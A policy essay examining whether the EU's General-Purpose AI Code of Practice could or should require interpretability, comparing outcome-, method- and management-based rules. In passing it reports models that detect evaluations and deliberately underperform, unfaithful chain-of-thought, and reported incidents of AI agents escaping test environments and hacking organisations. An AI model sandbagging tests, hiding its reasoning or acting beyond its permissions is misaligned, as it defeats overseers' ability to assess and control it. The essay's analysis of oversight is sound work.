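# Should AI codes of practice require interpretability? Rules about results, rules about methods, and duties to disclose

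## The Code of Practice, systemic risk and interpretability

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help AI developers comply with the EU's AI Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different kinds of task. One of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most capable models. In that chapter, they commit to keeping the large-scale risks of those models acceptable, and they largely choose how to do so. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations in order to explain or predict its behavior, whereas most safety tests look only at what a model writes or does. Some people in AI safety want European rules to require developers to do interpretability work.

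Users of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, briefly debated such a rule in spring 2025. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* (2025), a post on the forum, urged researchers to answer a Commission consultation that closed on 22 May. In the comments, the poster complained that the Code's third draft, then the latest, was vague about misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend) and, as far as the poster could see, did not mention interpretability. A commenter whose safety organisation had supported the Code replied that it is "meant to be outcome based", and that it mentions evaluations mainly because the Act does. The commenter added that "Prescribing interpretability isn't something the code can do, and also probably shouldn't", because the techniques were not yet good enough to be compulsory. The poster mostly conceded,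 but hoped for something later like the proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers should have to disclose how they use interpretability before release.

The commenter's sentence combines two claims that need different support. The first is that the Code *cannot* prescribe interpretability. The wording of the Act and the Code settles this question of legal authority, and experiments have no bearing on it. If the claim is true, the Code could not require even a flawless lie detector for language models until legislators changed the Act. The second is that the Code *should not* prescribe interpretability. This claim depends on the state of the technology, so someone who held it in April 2025 might reasonably drop it two years later.

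The commenter also gave two reasons for "cannot", and they are in tension. An outcome-based rule states the result a developer must reach and leaves the means open, so a compulsory technique seems out of place in it. But evaluating a model is also a procedure, and the commenter says the Code includes it because the Act does. If looking inside a model is one way of evaluating it, the Act's mention of evaluation might cover interpretability.

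### The Act, the Code and the AI Office

The AI Act is binding law. It requires all developers of general-purpose models, which it calls providers, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers whose models carry systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55, summarised in a guide to the Code by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and attack.

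Systemic risk here means only a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that has a significant impact on the EU market. The first test in practice is computing power. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties. In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier.

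Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but gives little idea of what would count as doing so. The Code exists to fill that gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it over three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants. The Code is guidance, and the European Commission states that it creates no obligations of its own and does not extend those in the Act, which is the best official support for the "cannot" claim. A company may decline to sign and show compliance another way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing.

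Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the regulator concentrates on whether the company keeps to the Code. But in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories acknowledged that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET overstated the effect of signing when it wrote that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European standards bodies have yet to produce for these models.

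An interpretability "mandate" in the Code would therefore be weaker than the word suggests. It would commit only the companies that signed the Code, and perhaps not all of them, because the third draft's preamble left signatories free to decide whether to sign later updates. It would affect other companies only indirectly, by indicating how much rigour the regulator expects from anyone who complies another way.

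Signatories must look for systemic risks of many kinds, including risks to public health and to fundamental rights, but they must always assess four. In the European Commission's Chapter these "specified systemic risks" are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where a model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
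- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- harmful manipulation, where a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Interpretability matters more for some of these risks than for others, and most of the interest in requiring it comes from loss of control. Evaluators can test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen by giving it the relevant tasks and grading its answers. Loss of control is harder to examine from outside because the Chapter lists deception among the causes of that risk, and its glossary gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately does badly in it. Such a model might give the same answers as a safe one throughout the evaluation.

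The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises all this and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million and that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, the Office normally starts with a request for information under Article 91 and may then evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient. The power to evaluate does not depend on the Code, so in principle a regulator with enough specialists could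 examine a model's internals even if the developer had not promised to do so.

It is doubtful that the Office has enough specialists. The drafting chairs had asked for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 worked on safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On the eve of enforcement, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported a further 38 posts.

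The first requests went out within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received them. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Virkkunen later told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had asked, among other things, how the largest companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

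During the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked three organisations during tests. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told the journalists that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the new questions also covered reports that the latest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A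 spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

None of the questions reported so far mentions interpretability by name, although the one about monitoring comes close. A revision of the Code could also add an interpretability requirement. The European Commission has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027.

### Looking inside a model

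A language model is a very large mathematical function. It divides a text into short pieces called tokens, represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that transform them. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how the layers transform the lists, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate lists, which vary with the text. For example, the activations at the word "bank" depend on whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

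People cannot read activations directly, because a single list may contain thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. Interpretability methods extract something readable from these numbers.

The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build one for truthfulness, researchers gather statements they know to be true or false, run them through the model and record the list of activations *h* for each. They then look for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is near 1 for the false statements and near 0 for the true ones. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1.) A high score on a new statement is evidence that the activations carry information about falsehood. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting something else that happened to separate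 the two sets of examples.

A probe finds only what its makers decided to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to approximate the activations as a sum, *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ. The *d*'s are a fixed dictionary of patterns, typically far more than *h* has entries, and the *f*'s record how strongly each pattern is present. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many patterns, so nearly all the *f*'s are zero for any one text. Researchers hope that each pattern will then correspond to a single concept. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic applied the method to one of the company's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a pattern that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and at photographs of it. The method does not name its patterns, so each name is a guess, made by people or other models, at what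 the texts that activate the pattern have in common.

A more ambitious approach is to look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts inside the model that together perform an identifiable task. In a well-known example from 2022, researchers studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this to 26 of the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. To test an explanation like this, researchers switch off or overwrite a part and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

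Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. This is useful and much easier than the methods described above, but the chain of thought is text that the model produces, so monitoring it is a behavioural test, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability yields white-box tests, which also use the weights or activations. The difference matters because a model can reach an answer by steps that it never writes down. The European Commission's text of the Chapter reflects this. It gives "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" as an example of an undesirable tendency, and it lists activations and chains of thought separately when describing the access that evaluators should have.

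The other practice is the explanation of an individual decision. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a significant decision made solely by a computer can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons. "Your existing debts are too high for your income" may be an adequate answer, and a lender can often work it out by varying the inputs to its scoring system and watching the result, without examining the system's internal workings. Such an explanation tells one person about one decision, whereas a regulator concerned with loss of control needs to know how a model would act across a vast range of situations, including some that nobody has tried. The word "explainability" is used for both, which causes confusion. The Chapter's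 appendix lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk, but the word "interpretability" appears nowhere in the Chapter.

### Tests and mitigations

*The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* invited comment on, among other topics, "what kinds of model evaluations or interpretability audits should qualify as systemic risk mitigation". The reply about the Code used the same framing when it judged the techniques not good enough to be mandatory "for mitigating systemic risks". But an audit detects or measures a risk without lowering it, so it is not a mitigation. Finding a crack in a bridge, for example, does not make the bridge safer until someone repairs it or closes the road.

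The Code's structure depends on this difference. Under the European Commission's Chapter, a signatory identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses them (partly through model evaluations), and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it applies mitigations and repeats the assessment. The glossary defines a model evaluation as a technique of risk assessment. The examples of safety mitigations are instead removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting who has access.

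Most interpretability work is a form of risk assessment. Suppose that a developer runs a probe for deception over 5,000 transcripts from its pre-release evaluations and finds a cluster of high scores. The developer now knows more about the model and may retrain it, delay the release or examine those transcripts more closely, but running the probe has not changed how dangerous the model is. The same is true when developers use a sparse autoencoder to find a component associated with being tested, or identify a circuit that accounts for a refusal.

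The same probe becomes a mitigation when the developer connects it to the running service, so that a high score blocks an answer or sends it to a human reviewer before it can do any damage. It is not an exact fit with the Chapter's examples, because it reads the model's activations rather than its input or output, but the list is only illustrative and closes with "other emerging safety mitigations". Changing the activations directly, for instance by suppressing a component that developers associate with some dangerous behaviour, would also be a mitigation.

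The two uses call for different standards of accuracy. If the probe wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand, it raises about five false alarms over 5,000 transcripts, which an analyst can clear in a morning. On a service with 100 million requests a day, the same error rate wrongly blocks 100,000 answers daily. Misses matter more in testing. A filter that lets through one bad answer in ten still stops the other nine, but a developer that releases a model because a test found nothing may be relying on a single result. If that result is wrong, every user receives the dangerous model. People also try to get past filters, so signatories must test their mitigations under attack as well as in ordinary use.

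The commenter's 2025 judgement was thus about interpretability as a mitigation. Even if it was correct, a probe too unreliable to block answers automatically might still give evaluators evidence they could not get any other way. A rule requiring developers to gather such evidence would need a separate justification from a rule requiring them to install the probe as a filter.

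## Rules about results and rules about methods

Lawmakers could write a requirement to gather interpretability evidence in several ways, and an objection that rules out one version may not apply to another. Scholars of regulation developed terms for these choices in older fields, such as food processing and pollution control. Fire safety in an apartment block illustrates the terms well because the danger is familiar and each kind of rule has an obvious example.

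### Kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the regulator intervenes when a firm makes plans, when it acts on them, or when its actions produce results that affect other people.

An *outcome-based rule* requires a particular result. The owner of an apartment block might have to ensure that every resident can reach the street before smoke blocks the stairs. Sprinklers or a second staircase might achieve this, and the owner is free to choose whichever is cheaper. Coglianese and Lazer use the more common name, performance-based regulation.

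A *method rule*, which they call technology-based, requires particular actions. The same owner might have to install sprinklers on every floor. An inspector can easily check compliance by looking at the ceilings. But the owner complies by installing the sprinklers even if the stairs would still fill with smoke, and breaks the rule by leaving them out even if a better design makes the building safer.

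A *management-based rule* applies to the planning. The owner must work out how a fire could start and spread, decide what to do about it, train the staff, keep records and revise the plan when something goes wrong. The US Department of Agriculture has had such a rule for meat and poultry plants since 1996. Each plant must identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and plan what to do if a measurement exceeds it. Each plant chooses its own limits and technology, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

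A *duty to disclose* might require the owner to post the latest fire inspection report in the lobby. Coglianese and Lazer do not treat disclosure as a separate kind of rule. If the purpose is to inform tenants, they regard disclosure as the regulation's goal, which a regulator could pursue with any of the other instruments. If the purpose is to make the owner pay attention to the stairs, they count it as an elementary management-based rule, because gathering information is the first step in management. Disclosure is still worth treating separately, because an owner can usually comply by publishing the report even when its findings are bad.

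Real laws mix these types. A rule that requires sprinklers "or another measure that protects residents equally well" is a method rule with an equivalence clause. European product law has followed a related pattern since 7 May 1985, when ministers approved the New Approach. Legislation states the essential requirements, preferably in terms of performance, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. A manufacturer who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements, but may use another method after proving that it meets them too. Harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models would be part of this system, but they do not exist yet.

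The labels can also mislead, because a rule about results may in practice require a particular method. "Water must reach any burning room within sixty seconds" specifies a result, but almost the only way to comply is to install sprinklers. A rule about results leaves firms free to choose their method only to the extent that more than one method can achieve the result.

### Five duties that "mandating interpretability" could mean

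People who argue about an interpretability mandate may have any of five duties in mind.

| Duty | In the apartment block | For a language model | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a named technique | Inspect the wall cavities with a specified camera | Train a sparse autoencoder and examine which components are active during safety tests | Method rule |
| Do interpretability testing of the firm's choice | Inspect the wall cavities by any suitable means and record the findings | Examine the model's internals by any suitable means and record the findings | Management-based rule that fixes the kind of evidence |
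| Establish a stated fact about the internals | Show that the cavities contain nothing combustible | Show that the model has no internal signal for "this is a test" that changes its behaviour | Outcome-based rule about an intermediate result |
| Give assessors white-box access | Let fire inspectors open the walls | Let outside evaluators work with the weights and activations | Audit provision, usually part of a management-based rule |
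| Disclose what was done | Publish the findings, or the fact that nobody looked | Publish which interpretability tests preceded release, what they found, or that there were none | Duty to disclose |

"Prescribing interpretability" most naturally means writing a rule that names a technique, and this kind of rule is the hardest to write. If the rule only required developers to train a sparse autoencoder, a developer could train a small one on a single layer, glance at the output and claim compliance. To prevent that, the drafters would have to specify which layers to cover, how many components to use, how much reconstruction error to allow and who interprets the components. Each added detail makes the rule harder to evade but also makes it go out of date sooner.

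Leaving the choice of test to the firm avoids that problem. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for regulating AI mainly through management-based rules. They suggest that such rules could require practices like red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The rules could require interpretability testing too. Coglianese and Crum also describe a milder duty for a costly training method that uses human experts' judgements to steer what a model learns. Firms would not have to adopt the method, but would have to consider it and explain whether and how they should use it. Under a similar duty, a developer could decline to do interpretability work if it explained why in writing. Coglianese and Crum discuss interpretability research as a way for people to keep control of AI tools, but do not settle how much of it should be compulsory.

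A duty to establish a fact about a model's internals is outcome-based in form, because it leaves the means open. The argument for such a duty is that a system can produce good results for bad reasons. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a chest X-ray model that classifies images by the timestamps in their corners instead of by anything in the patient's chest. It might score well on the hospital's own images and fail elsewhere. A requirement to show which features it relies on could expose the fault before the model was used elsewhere.

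The fact to be established is only a proxy for safety. Regulators often accept proxies. Coglianese and Lazer mention carbon dioxide, where a regulator can calculate emissions from the fuel burned and needs no detector on the chimney. That works because the chemistry is certain, but nobody has an equally firm rule for predicting a model's future conduct from its activations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper on which features of AI development should trigger regulation, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that legislators can yet write dangerous properties of models into law. Their example is a robust propensity to deceive, and they point out that experts still disagree about how to measure such properties and which of them would be alarming. If no existing method can establish the fact, a duty to establish it before release also amounts to a ban on release, whether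 or not the legislators intended one.

Access and disclosure duties depend much less on the state of interpretability science. A right to inspect a model's internals is workable even if inspectors find nothing or lack the tools to understand what they see. Objections to this white-box access mainly concern the theft of weights and trade secrets. A developer that has done no interpretability work can comply with a disclosure duty by saying so in one sentence.

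This explains why the two people in the LessWrong exchange could nearly agree. The commenter's doubts about the techniques are strong reasons not to require a particular technique, or proof of a fact that the techniques cannot reliably establish, but only weak reasons to oppose the disclosure duty that the poster fell back on.

### The argument for leaving the method open

The preference for rules about results is old and respectable enough to appear in trade law. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* tells member states to frame technical regulations for products "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics", wherever appropriate. The agreement concerns goods, so it may not apply to a model that a company offers as an online service, but the reasoning behind the preference is general. Set out as premises, it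 runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms know more than regulators about how to achieve the result.
2. Methods improve faster than regulators can rewrite rules.
3. Firms differ, so a method that suits one may be wasteful or useless at another.
4. The regulator can observe whether a firm has achieved the result, and can tell that the firm is responsible for it.
5. Therefore the regulator should require the result and leave the method to the firm.

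The first three premises are reasons not to prescribe a method. They support a management-based rule, or no rule at all, as well as they support a rule about results, and they do not show that a rule about results would work. The case for a rule about results depends on the regulator's ability to observe those results.

Frontier AI firms almost certainly know more about the technology than regulators do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government, and Europe seems to have the same problem, judging by the AI Office's staff numbers. Regulators who prescribe methods without enough knowledge can do harm. For example, Coglianese and Crum consider a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate from data that correlate with race, such as zip codes, and the ban may prevent developers from discovering that it does.

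But a firm can know more than the regulator and still not know enough. Fire engineers understand how smoke moves, so a building owner who hires one can expect a design that works. If developers have no reliable way to detect a concealed aim in a model, letting them choose a method does not give them one. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms generally understand the means better than regulators do, but add that firms lack the motivation to bear the costs of achieving social goals or to reveal what they know. A regulator's ignorance also causes trouble for outcome-based rules, because an office that cannot judge which test to require may also struggle to judge whether a developer's favourable result is genuine.

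Compulsory password changes show how a required method can remain in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. For decades, many organisations made their staff choose a new password every few months so that a stolen one would soon stop working. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped to spread the practice through guidance it issued in the early 2000s. But someone who has to keep inventing passwords is likely to replace "Summer09!" with "Autumn09!", which a thief with the old password can guess. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina tested this on the password histories of more than 7,000 old university accounts. For about 17% of the accounts, an attacker who knew an earlier password could find the next one in fewer than five guesses.

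NIST dropped the advice in June 2017 and instead advised organisations to require a new password only when there was evidence that the old one had leaked. In 2025 it prohibited them from requiring regular changes. The first change in the guidance came seven years after the North Carolina study, and rules elsewhere took longer. The payment card industry's security standard still requires a new password every 90 days for some systems that rely on a password alone, although since 2022 it has accepted continuous analysis of an account's security as a substitute. The burden was mainly users' time, so it is hard to total, but an organisation of 10,000 people who each spend five minutes on a new password four times a year loses about 3,300 working hours annually.

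A rule that requires a particular interpretability method could soon be out of date. A rule drafted soon after the 2022 work on GPT-2 small might have required developers to look for circuits, and one drafted two years later might have required sparse autoencoders. Requiring a method can also slow the search for a better one. Coglianese and Lazer observe that firms obliged to invest in a particular pollution control may come to rely on it and neglect changes that would reduce their use of polluting chemicals. Few specialists can do interpretability work, and a developer would have to assign some of them to the required technique even if they thought another was more promising.

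Ball and Ramakrishnan report a similar failure in a rule about which models a law should cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer before responding. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. The drafters had chosen a reasonable proxy for danger, but a new way of building models weakened it within weeks.

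A rule that names a method can still work. Drafters can put the technique in a document that is easy to revise, or add a clause allowing equivalent substitutes, as the payment card industry did. But somebody must then decide whether a substitute is equivalent, and that judgement needs much of the expertise whose absence was the reason for not naming a technique. The password case also shows the risk of requiring a method too early, because organisations made it compulsory before anyone had properly tested whether it worked.

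**Differences between firms.** Coglianese and Lazer call an industry homogeneous if most firms operate in a similar way and their technology is stable over time. A regulator can then find one method that suits nearly all of them. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is the opposite, with examples ranging from self-driving cars to social media feeds and hiring software. Their argument is convincing for AI as a whole, but less convincing for the few companies that the Code's safety chapter was meant to cover, because most of them train large language models in broadly similar ways. Their technology is not stable, though, so for them the argument from differences mostly repeats the argument from pace.

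Each probe is specific to one model, so a regulator could not issue a standard probe for every developer to run. It could at most standardise how developers build and check their probes.

### When the regulator cannot see the result in time

In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns that outcome-based rules can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. His examples come mostly from ordinary products.

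Some rules failed because they defined the result too narrowly. According to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), American regulators once required containers for medicines and dangerous household products to resist children. Manufacturers complied, but many adults also struggled to open the containers and then left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags had to pass a crash test with dummies the size of an average man, and bags that passed created additional risks for children and smaller adults. A developer required to score well on a list of safety tests has a similar incentive to train its models for those tests.

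In other cases the rule defined the right result, but firms cheated on the test. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that detected the official laboratory test and reduced its diesel cars' emissions only during the test. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the resulting judgment at $14.7 billion and note that regulators had faced a very similar evasion about twenty years earlier. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, who agreed to pay $83 million. Coglianese concludes in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured".

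The case closely resembles that of a language model that behaves well because it has detected an evaluation, but it does not show that regulators must look inside the system. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. This made the behavioural test harder to distinguish from normal use, and investigators examined the software only afterwards. The researchers could test this way because a car produces emissions on every journey, where anyone with the equipment can measure them.

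Fire safety lacks this advantage. The result that matters is whether residents get out of a real fire, and inspectors cannot set fire to an occupied building to test that. They rely on evidence that predicts the result, such as timed drills and furnace tests of doors. An outcome-based fire code is therefore only as good as these predictions. The predictions are fairly reliable for conventional buildings, because engineers have long experience of how common materials burn, but much less reliable for a material that no one has used before.

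New Zealand learned the same lesson from leaking houses. Layton recounts in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the Building Act 1991 replaced rules on how to construct buildings with a performance-based system, in order to encourage innovation and efficiency. The new building code came into force on 1 January 1993 and, among other things, required outside walls to keep out water that could damage the building. Builders used their freedom to put up houses with smooth cladding fixed directly to the timber frame, often with little roof overhang and, increasingly, with untreated timber. Water entered through small gaps and could not drain away, so the frames rotted behind walls that looked sound. By the time the owners noticed, officials had long since approved the houses, and in many cases the builder had gone out of business.

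The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion, about 6% of the country's annual output (cited in Zuccollo and Hensen, *Weathertight buildings*, 2012). Higher estimates reached NZ$33 billion, assuming repairs to 110,000 homes at an average of NZ$300,000 each.

Zuccollo and Hensen note that earlier reviews had blamed the performance-based legislation itself. The legislators' response suggests a narrower diagnosis. The replacement regime of 2004 was more conservative but still performance-based, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the country's building control system. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes the failure partly to confusing risk, where the odds can be assessed, with uncertainty, where there is no sound basis for estimating them. New combinations of cladding and framing were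 uncertain in this sense. Local authorities applied the code separately and had only weak channels for learning from one another's failures, and neither insurance nor lawsuits identified and priced the main causes. On this account, the problem was the freedom to use untested methods in a system that took years to detect their failures.

That diagnosis applies to some AI risks and not to others. If a chatbot gives users false medical advice, the bad answers appear in ordinary use, testers can reproduce them, and the developer is easy to identify. An outcome-based rule could work tolerably well there. Loss of control is more like the rotting frame. The harm itself might be the first clear evidence, and people disagree about whether any behavioural test would reveal a well-hidden misaligned aim beforehand. A rule that requires the developer to keep such a risk acceptable still sets a target,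 but the regulator has to judge from predictive evidence whether the developer has met it.

### Rules for the case where neither result nor method will do

Coglianese and Lazer reduce the choice to two conditions. An outcome-based rule is viable if the regulator can easily measure the result, and a method rule is viable if the firms are alike and their technology is stable. In the hardest case, where neither condition holds, they find a strong theoretical justification for management-based rules, other things being equal. Frontier developers' work on loss of control fits this case reasonably well, since the result is hard to measure and the methods keep changing.

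Some evidence suggests that management-based rules reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite studies which found that toxic air pollution was lower in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food processors had to draw up safety plans. Researchers could count the harm in both fields, but they cannot do so for a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Evidence of whether such rules work is therefore missing in the same circumstances that make them attractive.

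Rules that require firms to plan typically fail when a firm produces the plan and changes nothing. The Massachusetts toxic chemicals law, when Coglianese and Lazer studied it in 2003, made this easier because it required firms to analyse their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions, but not to carry out the plans, which were also confidential. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found shortfalls in accountability among regimes that regulate systems or results instead of prescribing actions, with cases from building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. He thought these shortfalls could allow subtle forms of capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. If a code required interpretability testing but let developers choose the tests, a developer could run one crude probe, report that it found nothing and do no more.

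Auditors are the usual safeguard, but Coglianese and Crum point out that nobody can successfully examine an algorithm if the firm discloses nothing about its training or operation. White-box access and disclosure can therefore support compulsory testing as well as serve as weaker substitutes for it. If a developer must report which layers it probed, on what data and with what error rate, an outside specialist can recognise a token effort, and a specialist with access to the activations can repeat the test.

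A system built mainly on management-based rules can also contain a few fixed requirements. Coglianese and Crum would accept them where a problem is well specified and the best practice is apparent, such as a rule that a chatbot must provide crisis hotline information when a user asks for self-harm instructions. The drafters of that rule can say exactly when it applies and what the model should do. To require an interpretability technique as precisely, drafters would have to know which risk it detects and what a developer should do about a positive result.

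## What the text of the Code allows it to require

The claim that the Code cannot require interpretability could mean three things: that the AI Act gives nobody the power to put a named technique into a code of practice, that the Code's outcome-based design leaves no room for one, or that no drafter could describe the requirement precisely enough for a developer to follow and a regulator to check. A revision of the Code could address the second or third problem, but not a limit in the Act.

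### What the Act authorises

Article 55 of the Act requires a specific method, adversarial testing, so it is not purely "outcome based". *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) quotes the article's first duty in full. Providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing, of which red-teaming is one form, as part of that evaluation. The Code's long provisions on evaluation put this duty into practice, so the LessWrong commenter was right about their origin.

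The Act names adversarial testing but not interpretability, so it is fair to read it as a choice by legislators not to require interpretability in the Act itself. The omission is weaker evidence that a code cannot require it, because adversarial testing follows the word "including" and is only one part of a wider duty to evaluate. A test that reads a model's activations to find out whether the model is hiding a capability is an evaluation in any ordinary sense. Some adversarial tests already use a model's internals. For example, testers use a model's weights to calculate which string of odd characters will make it answer a request that it normally refuses.

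Under Article 56, a code of practice should include measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, and these must be proportionate to the risks. It would be hard for a code to cover procedures without sometimes prescribing methods. Annex XI lists the technical documentation that providers must keep. For models with systemic risk, this includes a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, whether the provider used public protocols or other methodologies. A developer that ran white-box tests would have to describe them, but the annex does not require anyone to run them. The Code covers these records in Measure 10.1 of its Safety and Security Chapter (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the full text by one of the vice-chairs). These provisions neither mention interpretability nor exclude it.

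The experts who drafted the Code evidently did not think that the Act stopped them from specifying how companies should work. In the second draft, written with legal advice from the AI Office, Oliver and colleagues suggested a preliminary target for larger signatories of devoting 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research. For the most serious risks, they suggested that developers put 75% as many engineering hours into drawing out a model's full abilities as they put into their largest project outside safety. The drafters dropped all such indicators from the third draft, as published by the European Commission, and told readers not to expect them in the final version. A proposal in a draft proves little about the law, and the chairs later referred to "challenging legal constraints", without explaining them, in a statement that Zacherl reproduces. But it would be odd for the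 drafters to have proposed such detailed targets if the Act plainly barred rules about methods.

The more serious legal limit is proportionality. Under the drafting principles in the European Commission's third draft, a proportionate measure is suitable for its purpose, necessary for it and not excessively burdensome. A commitment to probe every new model for signs of deception before release would be suitable only if probes revealed something about deception, and necessary only if no less burdensome test revealed as much. Experiments cannot show whether a code may include such a commitment at all, but they are needed to decide whether a particular commitment is proportionate. This limit would be no great obstacle to requiring a technique that works, and if a technique does not work, the legal limit adds little to the practical reasons for not requiring it.

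### A code that is only partly about outcomes

The chairs, Oliver and colleagues, called their approach outcome-based when explaining the Code's treatment of safety mitigations. Some respondents to the first draft had asked for more detail on which mitigations companies must adopt. The chairs replied that the field had few established solutions and that a fixed set might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive", so an outcome-based approach was "likely most effective". This is a judgement about good policy, which later drafters are free to revise. The same draft was far more specific about evaluations, even stating that other researchers should have reproduced half of those used as evidence for the highest tier of risk.

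In Measure 4.1, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) leaves each signatory to write its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The final text does not fix an outcome, whereas a building code might specify how long a door must resist fire. For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. For loss of control, one tier could be a model that completes some of the steps needed to copy itself to an outside server, and the next a model that completes all of them unaided. The signatory must then justify why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

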